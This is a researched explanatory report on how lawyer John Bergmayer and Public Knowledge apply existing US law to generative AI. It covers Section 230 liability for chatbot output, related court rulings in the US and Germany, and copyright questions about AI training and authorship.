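# John Bergmayer and Public Knowledge on how existing law applies to AI

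## Bergmayer's reading of platform law before generative AI, 2018 to January 2023

John Bergmayer is an American lawyer and the legal director of Public Knowledge, a non-profit consumer-rights group in Washington. Since 2023 he has written, alone and with colleagues, about how laws older than generative AI apply to it. These writings cover who is responsible for a chatbot's false statement, whether a developer may copy books to build a model, and what competition law can do about AI in search. They are few, and much of their argument rests on positions he had already taken about social networks and online shops.

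Public Knowledge lists Bergmayer's fields as telecommunications, media, internet and intellectual property. He had been a summer clerk at the group before joining as a staff attorney in the year he earned his law degree from the University of Colorado, and Public Knowledge assigned him to work on television set-top boxes and broadband. In *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*, Bergmayer, Petros and Feld (2023) state the group's aims as freedom of expression, an open internet, and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. (An amicus brief is a filing that offers a court arguments from someone who is not a party to the case.) The three lawyers also declare that nobody contributed money to the brief, though this declaration does not cover the group's general funding.

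### The law and the technology

Under common law, the judge-made law behind most American defamation and injury claims, a publisher who prints someone else's libel is liable for it along with the author. Section 230, a 1996 US statute, changes this online. Its key sentence bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A newspaper's website is the information content provider of its own articles and can be sued for libel over them, while readers are the providers of the comments they post below.

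Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York decision that made a platform that moderated its users' posts responsible for everything it left up. In CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Section 230* issue (2021), Bergmayer calls that decision poorly reasoned and doubts it would have become national law. He also notes that Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims, so other rules govern copyright disputes.

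Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a user's request. Developers train a model by running it on large amounts of existing material and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that material well. A trained language model uses those weights to generate its answer word by word. Although other people's writing shaped the weights, the answer may contain sentences that nobody has written before.

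Training usually involves copying, and much of the copied material is under copyright. The main American defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use. A transformative use, one with a new purpose or character, weighs towards fair use.
- The nature of the copied work. Copying facts is easier to justify than copying fiction.
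- The amount taken, and how central that portion is to the work.
- The effect of the use on the market for the original, or on its value.

### The *Gonzalez* brief

*Gonzalez v. Google* gave the Supreme Court its first full opportunity to interpret Section 230. The plaintiffs were relatives of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State (ISIS) gunmen killed in Paris in 2015. They argued that Google's YouTube had recommended ISIS videos to users it identified as likely to be interested in them. According to Bergmayer and colleagues, the plaintiffs distinguished YouTube's recommendations from search results because users had not asked for them. They also argued that the web addresses and notifications pointing to the videos were YouTube's own information. The US government instead faulted YouTube for its own conduct in designing and running algorithms that sent users a message distinct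 from the videos themselves.

Public Knowledge filed a brief supporting Google on 18 January 2023. Bergmayer, Alex Petros and Harold Feld signed it. They argued that YouTube's conduct was publishing, but they did not defend that conduct and allowed that it might be culpable.

In defamation law, to publish something is to communicate it to at least one person other than its target, whether or not that person asked for it. Showing old material to a new audience counts as a fresh publication. Bergmayer and colleagues concede that many recommendations, such as a favourable film review or a bare link to an article, do not republish anything. In their view, YouTube's system differs because it hosts the video and presents it to the viewer ready to play. They also argue that using an algorithm does not change the analysis, since "display the most recent content first" is an algorithm too, and YouTube's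 differs from it only in degree.

They used a concession by the government, which had accepted that tools for sorting and finding posts do not make a website the co-developer of those posts. If such tools did, the government wrote, the statute's key provision would be "a dead letter". They replied in the brief that recommending is one way of organising. A heading such as "Today's Most Important Posts" does both, they argued, and so does a version selected for each reader.

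For causes of action that do not mention publication, the second step of the argument matters more than the first. It holds that Section 230 bars any claim that depends on the harmful content of third-party material, whatever the plaintiff calls it. This step relies on *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a 2009 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court said judges must ask whether the duty the defendant allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. A plaintiff therefore cannot avoid Section 230 by relabelling defamation as negligence. The brief also cites a case in which an appeals court rejected design-defect claims against the dating app Grindr because they amounted to a complaint about offensive user content. Under this test, Section 230 bars the claims in *Gonzalez* because they depend on what the ISIS videos contained.

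The third step limits the protection to content that providers neither write nor help to create. A site that compiles a "Recommended Videos of the Week" list and writes its own blurbs is liable for the blurbs but not for the videos. The leading case on helping to create content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit held a flatmate-matching site responsible because the unlawful content was a "collaborative effort" between the site and its subscriber. Bergmayer and colleagues read "development" in the statute to mean only this kind of creation, because if it also covered presenting finished material to new audiences, every publisher would be a developer and the protection would be meaningless.

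Two passages in the brief are relevant to generative AI, though the brief does not discuss it. In the first, the three lawyers write that a provider who transforms third-party content enough to change its "fundamental character" has created new content of its own. They cite *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), where the Ninth Circuit protected editing that leaves a text's "basic form and message" intact. *Batzel* supports them only by implication, because the quoted rule describes the editing that Section 230 covers and they infer what it does not cover. The inference is natural, but they give it only two sentences and offer no test for how much change is enough.

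In the second passage, they go further, writing that Section 230 does not let providers "repackage data, facts, and claims from third parties" as their own expression and escape liability. They cite *Brooks v. Thomson Reuters* (2021), a case about a data broker that sold dossiers on millions of people. The trial court found that the company had created the dossiers, though from third-party sources, and denied it Section 230 protection. They also give the example of a YouTube user who repeats a defamatory claim in his own words and cannot defend himself by saying that someone else provided the information first. The same reasoning, applied to a chatbot, gives the outline of Bergmayer's later position on AI output.

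### Publishing, but not business models

The repackaging passage is in the half of the brief on the limits of Section 230, where the three lawyers give three examples. An online marketplace that takes payment and handles shipping may be liable as the seller of a dangerous product, since selling is not publishing. A city may penalise a rental platform for completing unlawful bookings, as the Ninth Circuit held in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica*, because the penalty is for the transaction, not the listing. Lawmakers may also restrict the collection of personal data, even data a company collects solely to decide what to publish.

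The first two examples come from Bergmayer's article in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, "Section 230 Protects Speech, Not Business Models", and the heading of this part of the brief closely follows its title. In the article he asked whether Section 230 gives online firms an unfair advantage. He thought it did not when they host speech. A broadcaster airs 24 hours of material a day and produces much of it itself, while users upload about 720,000 hours to YouTube in the same time. He concluded that the two do different things, and that full publisher liability might make YouTube impossible even if regulators broke it into dozens of companies. He thought the advantage would be unfair if a platform could use the statute to escape rules that bind an offline firm doing the same thing.

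His evidence that courts can draw this distinction is decent but thinner than the confident title suggests. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon*, a case over a defective headlamp, the appeals court found that Section 230 did not block the claim, but Amazon still won because it was not a "seller" under Maryland law. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon*, the appeals court did treat Amazon as a seller, but the full court later vacated that ruling for rehearing, as the citation in the 2023 brief shows. Abbey Stemler, in the same issue of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, gives a less favorable account of the rental cases, in which platforms invoke Section 230 to slow and discourage local regulation. Even a city that wins can lose years to litigation. Zephyr Teachout, another contributor, would repeal the statute along with the rest of the 1996 framework, break up the large platforms and ban targeted advertising.

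Bergmayer had proposed narrowing Section 230 in August 2020, in Techdirt's *It Doesn't Make Sense To Treat Ads The Same As User Generated Content*. He argued that paid advertisements should lose the statute's protection entirely, leaving platforms with the same legal risk as print publishers. In his view, the usual justification for the statute, that nobody can vet millions of posts in advance, fits advertisements poorly. Advertisers are customers, and Google and Facebook already screen advertisements more heavily than posts. His examples of harm included fake customer-support lines, bogus rehab clinics and discriminatory housing notices, where the original fraudster is often untraceable and the platform keeps the revenue.

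Bergmayer accepted that his proposal would make advertising more expensive and slower to place, and might end self-service advertising as it exists. Several of Techdirt's readers objected that a small site has no control over what an advertising network sends it and could be ruined by one bad advertisement. He had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that the networks should have to defend small publishers and cover their losses. The proposal required an act of Congress, whereas his argument about sellers and rentals concerned existing law. Both depend on the observation that a commercial relationship gives a company knowledge and control that hosting alone does not.

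### Due process on dominant platforms

The brief ends by leaving the problem of harmful content to Congress and listing remedies other than a judicial exception: stronger antitrust policy, a digital regulator of the kind Feld had proposed, and procedural rights for users. The last was Bergmayer's idea. In *Even Under Kind Masters*, Bergmayer (2018) proposed that dominant platforms owe their users due process before, or promptly after, they suspend an account, remove content or cut off someone's income.

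He borrowed criteria for deciding which platforms are dominant from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. Besides market share, they include barriers to entry and control of a bottleneck, which for a platform might be an app store or access to data. He added social and political importance, with Twitter as the example. A user would bring a complaint, an impartial body would rule on dominance in that case, and later users could rely on the ruling.

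The procedural rights come from a 1975 article by Judge Henry Friendly. They include specific notice of the alleged violation, a tribunal independent of the platform, the chance to present evidence and question witnesses, and a written decision that gives reasons. Another right, which anticipates later arguments about automated decisions, would let users insist that a human make or ratify any decision against them. A platform would have to discard an algorithmic decision that it could not justify in the individual case.

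Bergmayer admitted that the scale of the problem was hard to know and that much of the evidence was anecdotal. He also left open whether legislation, regulation or some other mechanism should impose the duties. He argued that the American suspicion of concentrated power applies to private power as well, so his justification did not depend on calling platforms governments. When the paper came out, Public Knowledge said that dominant internet platforms may be new but raise familiar issues, and that old doctrines need adapting rather than discarding. Most of his later work fits that view.

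### The ruling and the courts since

In May 2023 the Supreme Court declined to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez* because the plaintiffs could not establish liability even without the statute. In a statement for Public Knowledge, Bergmayer said people often forget that Section 230 is "only a liability shield" and that without it plaintiffs "still have to state a plausible legal claim". He directed the remark at Congress, arguing that bills to strip protection from content moderation would achieve little because the First Amendment protects moderation anyway, and plaintiffs would still lose, but later and at greater expense.

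Lower courts are now divided on the question the Court left open. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, contrasts *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) with *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). In *M.P.* the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 to recommendation algorithms, much as the brief had urged. In *Anderson* the Third Circuit let claims proceed over harmful videos that TikTok had recommended to a child, reasoning that a feed curated by algorithm can in some circumstances be the platform's own product. Part of the brief supports the Third Circuit's reasoning over the brief's own position. It stressed that selecting material is expressive and often conveys endorsement, and if so, a court could easily treat that endorsement as the platform's own speech.

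They had also warned that any exception made by judges would leave the statute with little effect. That has not happened so far, according to Quinn Emanuel, which reports that courts still apply Section 230 broadly to moderation and display, while more plaintiffs frame their claims around product design. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 social media addiction suits continue without deciding whether Section 230 covers them. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court held that it had no jurisdiction over an appeal at that stage because the statute can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. This fits poorly with the benefit Bergmayer valued most in 2023, an early end to weak cases.

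The case closest to the facts of *Gonzalez* was *Patterson v. Meta*, which reached New York's highest court. Survivors of the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, and relatives of those killed, blamed social media companies for radicalising the gunman. A lower appeals court had held that Section 230 barred the claims. *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, describes the middle position the institute proposed to the top court. Under it, Section 230 would protect recommendation algorithms unless they materially contribute to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech.

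On 23 November 2026 the judges dismissed the suits by four votes to three, Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, they relied on causation rather than Section 230, finding the gunman's acts too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms. The law professor Eric Goldman points out a footnote that limits the ruling to cases where the allegedly addictive design harmed the attacker rather than the plaintiffs. Goldman (2026) concludes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that every doctrine would still be open to argument in an ordinary addiction suit.

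## Who is liable for what an AI system says, March 2023 to 2026

Seven weeks after filing the *Gonzalez* brief, Public Knowledge applied the same reading of Section 230 to chatbots in *Sorry Sydney*, a blog post of 8 March 2023. Sydney was the alter ego of Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search chatbot. Bergmayer wrote the post, according to a footnote in the group's later statement to the Senate. He argues that Section 230 as written does not cover the output of generative AI, and that Congress should not extend it.

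Bergmayer argues that a language model produces new text and changes its training material so much that treating the company as a mere publisher of other people's content "seems, frankly, disingenuous". He adds that even if the writers of the training material, the company and the user all help to create an answer, Section 230 would not protect the company, because even a partial role in creating the answer makes it an information content provider. The second argument is stronger, since a court could accept it without deciding how original a model's output is.

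His other reason is the *Gonzalez* brief's point about repackaged facts. He adapts its example of a YouTube user who repeats other people's claims in his own video, and extends it to a company whose model learned something from the web. He adds that third-party content does not have to appear verbatim, in full or with a label to keep its protection, which makes the boundary less sharp than his example suggests.

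### A linked page and an AI summary

Suppose a blogger falsely writes that a court convicted a dentist, Anna Hale, of fraud, and a search engine lists the page with its title and a line of its text. Under Section 230, the blogger is the falsehood's "information content provider" because the blogger created it. Hale can sue the blogger, but the statute bars a defamation claim against the search company for displaying what the blogger wrote.

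Now suppose the only page about Hale is an accurate newspaper report that she testified as a witness at someone else's fraud trial. The search engine's AI summary garbles this into a statement that she was convicted, which neither the newspaper nor anyone else had published. Section 230 covers only information from *another* provider, and the false sentence came from the search company's own system. Shielding the company would leave Hale with nobody to sue. As Brown (2026) recounts in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2023 that immunity for AI libel would cut off "any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

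The answer is less clear between these two cases. If the summary quotes the blogger's sentence verbatim, the blogger is still the author of that sentence. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that immunity often still applies when AI pulls out quotes and sources as a search engine does. But trimming a quotation until its meaning changes would create a new message, and *Batzel* protects only editing that preserves the original message.

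Liability is harder to assign when a chatbot closely paraphrases a blogger's accusation, because the wording is the company's but the accusation is still the blogger's. Bergmayer's point about restated facts favours holding the company liable, but he also concedes that protection does not depend on verbatim copying, and he does not say where to draw the line. A court following *Roommates.com* would look for whoever contributed the unlawful part, which is the blogger. *Defamation by chatbot*, a February 2026 Daily Journal article by a lawyer whose firm represents a plaintiff suing Google, concentrates on false information that existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it, where the case for liability is stronger.

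A user may also provide the falsehood by asking a chatbot to write a notice announcing Hale's conviction. It is hard to call the company a creator if the program only tidies the user's sentence, but if the program adds a court, a date and a prison term, the company has supplied defamatory details of its own.

*Bouck v. Meta* raised a similar problem. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate Facebook advertisements for a Chinese share fraud. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in northern California, rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage. He accepted that the tools would not have produced the text without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that the text was "still the creation of Meta". The same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which victims of a similar fraud complained that Meta's algorithms had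 amplified the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, says *Bouck* can be read to mean that the statute does not cover what a model newly creates, as opposed to what it replicates. Bergmayer took a similar position in 2023.

According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the same trial court had ruled in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a website does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate content. This also fits Bergmayer's view, since moderation, unlike writing advertisements, is part of publishing.

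### Why Bergmayer would not extend the shield

In the policy half of *Sorry Sydney*, Bergmayer argues that, with no broader law on AI in place, suits for negligence, defamation and other civil wrongs are among the few checks on companies that rush risky products to market. He says shielding those companies from such suits would let them keep the benefits while other people bore the harm. He thinks Section 230 is a good law for hosting because valuable services could not exist without it, but that nobody had made the same case for language models.

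Bergmayer was answering Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who agreed that the statute does not cover chatbots but wanted Congress to amend it to cover them at least in part. Perault warned that companies facing long lawsuits would deploy language models only where they could bear the potential costs. Bergmayer replied that he would welcome that.

Part of this reply is out of date. Bergmayer weighed speculative harms against speculative benefits and described ChatGPT as mostly "a fun toy". He also wrote that if the benefits became apparent and frivolous litigation seemed to be holding them back, "then we can revisit what liability looks like for AI". Few people would now dispute the benefits, so by his own test the remaining question is whether frivolous lawsuits are holding them back.

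Public Knowledge took the legal position to the Senate on 8 November 2023, when its president, Chris Lewis, gave a statement to an AI Insight Forum on privacy and liability. Lewis (2023) thanks Bergmayer and three other colleagues for their contributions. Only the conclusion on Section 230 carries a citation to Bergmayer's work, so the rest is best read as the group's view. Most of the statement concerns privacy. On liability Lewis says that the group has no comprehensive proposal, and makes three suggestions:

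- Legislators should check whether existing law already deals with a harm before they write "AI policy" for it.
- Liability should rest with developers and with the companies that deploy their models, because users can rarely see inside a system. Users should still answer for malicious or negligent use, including negligent publication of AI output.
- Whoever enforces the rules needs money, staff and expertise. A digital regulator could also create safe harbours, meaning exemptions for companies that meet set conditions.

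Lewis expects blame to be divided between developer and deployer according to the facts of each case, and asks Congress to give judges guidelines. *Sorry Sydney* does not address how to divide blame, which is an important question when one company builds a model and thousands of others put it into products.

Bergmayer appears never to have testified to Congress about AI. A list of AI work that Public Knowledge maintained until March 2024 includes Lewis's statement but no testimony from Bergmayer. His later comments on chatbot liability are also few. In May 2024 he told a reporter that AI answers could ruin publishers who rely on search traffic, and linked this to the question of liability. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, written after California passed a chatbot law in October 2025, repeats the group's position that Section 230 does not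 shield generative AI, but acknowledges that the question is unsettled and that "others make the case for it".

### The user's prompt and the small developer

Jess Miers made that case in March 2023, when she worked for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, she argues that ChatGPT creates nothing until a user prompts it, and that the user is therefore the information content provider. She compares the prompt box to the blank "additional comments" field in *Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit protected, though it held the site responsible for its own questions. She says the rest of the output derives from third-party text. Courts had already used that reasoning to protect Google's autocomplete suggestions and, in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, its automatic search snippets.

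Replying to a reader below the article, Miers conceded that the argument from remixed content "isn't the strongest" and relied mainly on the user's prompt. That argument works when a user dictates a libel, but it does little for the company in Hale's case, because a user who types "Who is Anna Hale?" contributes nothing defamatory. Miers also relies on the test of who materially contributed to the unlawfulness, but when a model invents a conviction, that contribution comes from the company's system.

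By early 2026 Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, had changed her reading of the statute. She told Brown that chatbot providers are at least partly creators of the output and so fall outside Section 230. She wants a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately bypasses reasonable safeguards. Her remaining disagreement with Bergmayer is over whether Congress should act.

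Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, objects on economic grounds. In R Street's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*, he predicts that ambiguity about liability will "haunt developers and investors". He thinks small firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run, could be "decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate".

Bergmayer had already responded to a version of this objection in Perault's article. He agreed that large companies can better afford litigation and that liability shields can promote competition. But he wrote that a restaurant chain can also better afford a food-poisoning suit than a small restaurant can, and nobody concludes that small restaurants should be freer to poison people. The analogy answers the objection for justified claims, but Thierer's complaint is about unjustified ones, which cost money to defeat.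 An open-source developer also cannot correct copies running on other people's machines.

Litigation is costly even for a defendant who would win. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* describes a suit against Google that Section 230 would end with a simple motion. Without the statute, Google would probably still win, but perhaps only after disclosing documents and arguing over what its algorithm could know. But extending Section 230 to AI might save less than this example implies, because the Ninth Circuit refused in August 2026 to hear Meta's early appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, calls the decision misguided because it makes early dismissal harder for services of every size. Lewis's safe harbours may be a better answer to Thierer, though neither Lewis nor Bergmayer says what a developer would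 have to do to qualify.

### Fault, causation and free speech

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove a case. In defamation, a plaintiff must show at least negligence, and a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024) consider whether harmful outputs such as false accusations create any liability risk under US law. They treat this as a key question because that risk gives companies a reason to invest in safety. Bergmayer assumes in his policy argument that liability risk has this effect.

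*Walters v. OpenAI* tested the assumption. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued over false statements ChatGPT had generated about him, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court had two main grounds: ChatGPT's warnings meant that no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors showed that it had been neither negligent nor malicious. The ruling is a problem for Bergmayer's argument if a standard disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim. The negligence finding fits his argument better, because OpenAI won partly by showing the kind of care he hoped the threat of lawsuits would produce.

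A Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, was more receptive in July 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false sexual assault accusations against him, and Adams let his suit proceed on ordinary defamation precedents. She also declined to rule out, before seeing any evidence, his theory that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Google may still win, but it will first face the kind of litigation that worries Thierer.

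*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 in February 2024. The suit alleges that the company's chatbot was to blame, which the company denies. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the case against the company, told Nolan that the company had not pleaded Section 230. He took this as a sign that the defence is probably not valid for chatbots. Furlong is not neutral, though, and defendants choose their arguments for many reasons. In its motion to dismiss, reproduced in part in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company relies first on the First Amendment and compares the suit to earlier failed ones over music, films and video games.

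The Florida trial court refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. It found that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care, given the foreseeable risks of chatbots that imitate people. It also said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." FIRE (2025), a free-speech group, urged the court to allow an immediate appeal on that point, arguing that developers express themselves when they train and tune a model, and that users do so when they prompt it.

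This defence is hard to reconcile with immunity under Section 230. If a chatbot's answers express its developer's choices, as FIRE and a contributor to Lawfare both maintain, they are the developer's own content. A company that wins with this free speech defence therefore concedes most of what Bergmayer argued about the statute.

The First Amendment could still defeat many claims. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes two foragers who sued the publisher of a mushroom guide after they relied on it and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher in 1991. It is still unclear whether judges will treat a chatbot like that book or like a defective product, and Bergmayer's post does not address the question.

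Causation is another obstacle. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Statutes other than Section 230 can also block a claim. The *Bouck* plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by alleging that Meta had helped to write the fraudulent advertisements, but Seeborg dismissed their suit in June 2026 because the same allegation made it a securities case, which federal law bars them from bringing under state law.

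### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The closest real counterpart to Hale's case is from Germany. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search links, said a Munich publisher was known for dubious business practices and connected it to companies that run subscription traps. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich granted the publisher and a related company a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

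German courts had long held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The Munich judges declined to extend this rule to the summaries for three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). First, Google's system had written in its own words and structure. Second, it had made claims found in none of the linked pages, and the source it cited first never mentioned the publishers. Third, the victims would have no adequate remedy if Google were not responsible, because the linked sites had said nothing false about them. The first two reasons resemble Bergmayer's argument about new content, and the third is Volokh's.

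Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that a summary would be much less useful if users had to verify it link by link. This is nearly the opposite of *Walters*, although the facts differ. The Georgia court relied on ChatGPT's warnings, while the Munich court found no warning in the summary itself.

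The ruling is weaker evidence about American law than its similar reasoning suggests, because Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to prove that they were false and that the defendant was at fault. The judges also did not decide whether Google is liable before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained on 2 February and a similar summary was still appearing on 10 February. Google is set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

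Other German courts are ruling similarly. A higher court in Hamm held the two directors of a cosmetic-treatment company responsible for a website chatbot that falsely described them as specialists, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that a 2024 Canadian decision reached a similar result.

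### Bills and state law

The American rulings on AI output described here all come from trial courts, so none binds other courts. Congress could settle the question, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked its most direct attempt, a 2023 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to exclude generative AI from Section 230. If Bergmayer reads the statute correctly, the bill was largely unnecessary. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because responsibility will vary with the application, the safeguards and the user's part in the result. Such an exclusion could also exclude a chatbot that merely quotes someone else accurately.

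California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still contest causation and foreseeability, and argue that others share the fault. This is close to the ordinary liability, with ordinary defences, that Bergmayer asked for in 2023.

The White House's AI framework advises against letting states penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Hale's claim over a garbled summary would probably survive such a rule, since no third party misused anything. The rule would matter more where a user sets out to do harm. In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse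 material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*, expects that the suit could also test the limits of Section 230.

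## Copyright in AI training and AI output, May 2023 to 2026

On 17 May 2023, two months after his post on chatbots, Bergmayer spoke at a US Copyright Office listening session on AI and turned to copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. *Opening Remarks* (Bergmayer 2023) deals mainly with what people make using AI tools. Public Knowledge made its case for training models on copyrighted work on 30 October, in *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia and Rose 2023), a reply to the Office's questions by two of his colleagues. Bergmayer did not sign the reply, so its arguments are theirs and the group's.

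### Owning AI output, and infringing with it

Bergmayer had assumed that AI tools would produce low-quality remixes without the human involvement that could justify copyright. He changed his mind after using them and seeing what more talented people had done. He said artists had found ways to make interesting work and deserved protection for it. In his view, any rights belong to the user, just as Adobe does not own what people make in Photoshop, and a company's terms and conditions cannot change who the author is. But one user of an AI tool cannot stop others from using it in a similar way, just as a photographer cannot stop others from photographing the same subject.

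He did not say how much a user has to contribute. Garcia and Rose thought the law was clear at the extremes and unworkable in between. They suggested asking applicants to document their process, and exploring a separate, cheaper right lasting perhaps five or ten years. In January 2025 the Copyright Office reported that existing law was adequate and that nobody had made the case for a separate right. It also concluded that prompts alone generally give users too little control for the users to count as authors. Users can own the parts they create themselves, and any creative arrangement or alteration of the output. Many of the artists Bergmayer had in mind would qualify under these rules, but someone who types a sentence and keeps the resulting picture would not.

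The Photoshop comparison is compatible with Bergmayer's Section 230 argument that the AI company at least partly creates a chatbot's answer, because copyright requires a human author and Section 230 does not. It is still awkward for that argument, because a developer sued over infringing output could cite it and point out that Adobe would not ordinarily be liable if a customer used Photoshop to copy a cartoon character.

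Bergmayer wanted no new test for whether output infringes. He said it infringes if it is substantially similar to a work in the training material, and otherwise does not. This is a little too simple, because a parody may be similar and still be fair use. The test's merit is that it leaves styles free for anyone to use. A new picture in a living painter's style would be lawful unless it nearly copied one of her paintings. Bergmayer thought letting people own general styles would be a mistake with wide consequences, and Garcia and Rose took the same view.

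His remarks leave open whether training is fair use and whether the user or the developer should be responsible for an infringing output. The Copyright Office asked the public the second question that August, but Garcia and Rose do not answer it.

Bergmayer also raised harms that copyright does not address well. He wanted the law to deal with convincing deepfakes and cloned voices without making parody of public figures legally risky, and he warned against protecting only celebrities. Garcia and Rose explain that state laws on name, image and likeness vary and generally cover only people whose likeness has commercial value. They broadly support an individual right against digital replicas, as long as nobody can sue over a generated face that resembles them by chance. In July 2024, the Copyright Office recommended a federal right against such replicas for everyone, but it declined to recommend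 protection for artistic style. The Take It Down Act of 2025 addresses part of the problem by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

### Public Knowledge's defence of training

Garcia and Rose divide the making of an AI system into dataset creation, model training and deployment, because different organisations often carry out each stage. A university or non-profit may assemble the dataset, a company may train a model on it, and another company may build the model into a product. The most obvious copying happens during dataset creation. Some datasets, such as the image collection LAION-5B, are only lists of links, but a developer must download the linked images to train on them.

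Garcia and Rose consider building a dataset to be generally fair use, and rely on two precedents. In the Google Books litigation, a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool that showed readers only snippets. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed Accolade, a games company, to copy Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. Garcia and Rose conclude from these cases that copying can be lawful when it is a preliminary step towards something new that does not itself infringe.

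They go further on training itself, arguing that it infringes no right and needs no fair use defence. Copyright gives owners a fixed list of rights, which does not include reading a book or looking at a picture. They argue that training is like reading because the system analyses each work for ideas and patterns, which copyright does not protect, and keeps no copy.

If a court did require a defence, they think all four factors would allow a finding of fair use. In their view, training is transformative because its purpose is to extract patterns, and the creative nature of the works matters less for the same reason. They consider using entire works acceptable because the finished model does not retain them. They also argue that the model does not replace the works in the market.

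The claim that training infringes no right has fared badly. In a pre-publication version of its report on training, released in May 2025, the Copyright Office found that developers make copies at several stages and that this copying infringes unless a defence applies. The Office also rejected the argument that all training is fair use because it resembles human learning. The fallback argument has done better, though part of it depends on what a finished model contains.

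### What a 20,000-to-1 ratio can show

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* describe training as storing pictures in compressed form. Garcia and Rose reply that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, take up 4 GB, while the smallest version of its training set contains about 80,000 GB of images. They write that no amount of compression could fit all of those images into the model.

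The ratio is 80,000 ÷ 4, or 20,000 to 1. The dataset has roughly two billion images, so the model has about two bytes per image, less than the three bytes a computer normally uses for the colour of one pixel. The model therefore cannot hold every picture. But two bytes is only an average, so Garcia and Rose's conclusion that the model "does not contain its training data within it" does not follow.

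If the model used one per cent of its capacity, 40 MB, to store particular pictures, it could hold a thousand of them at the dataset's average size of about 40 KB. That would be one picture in two million, and the overall ratio would still be 20,000 to 1.

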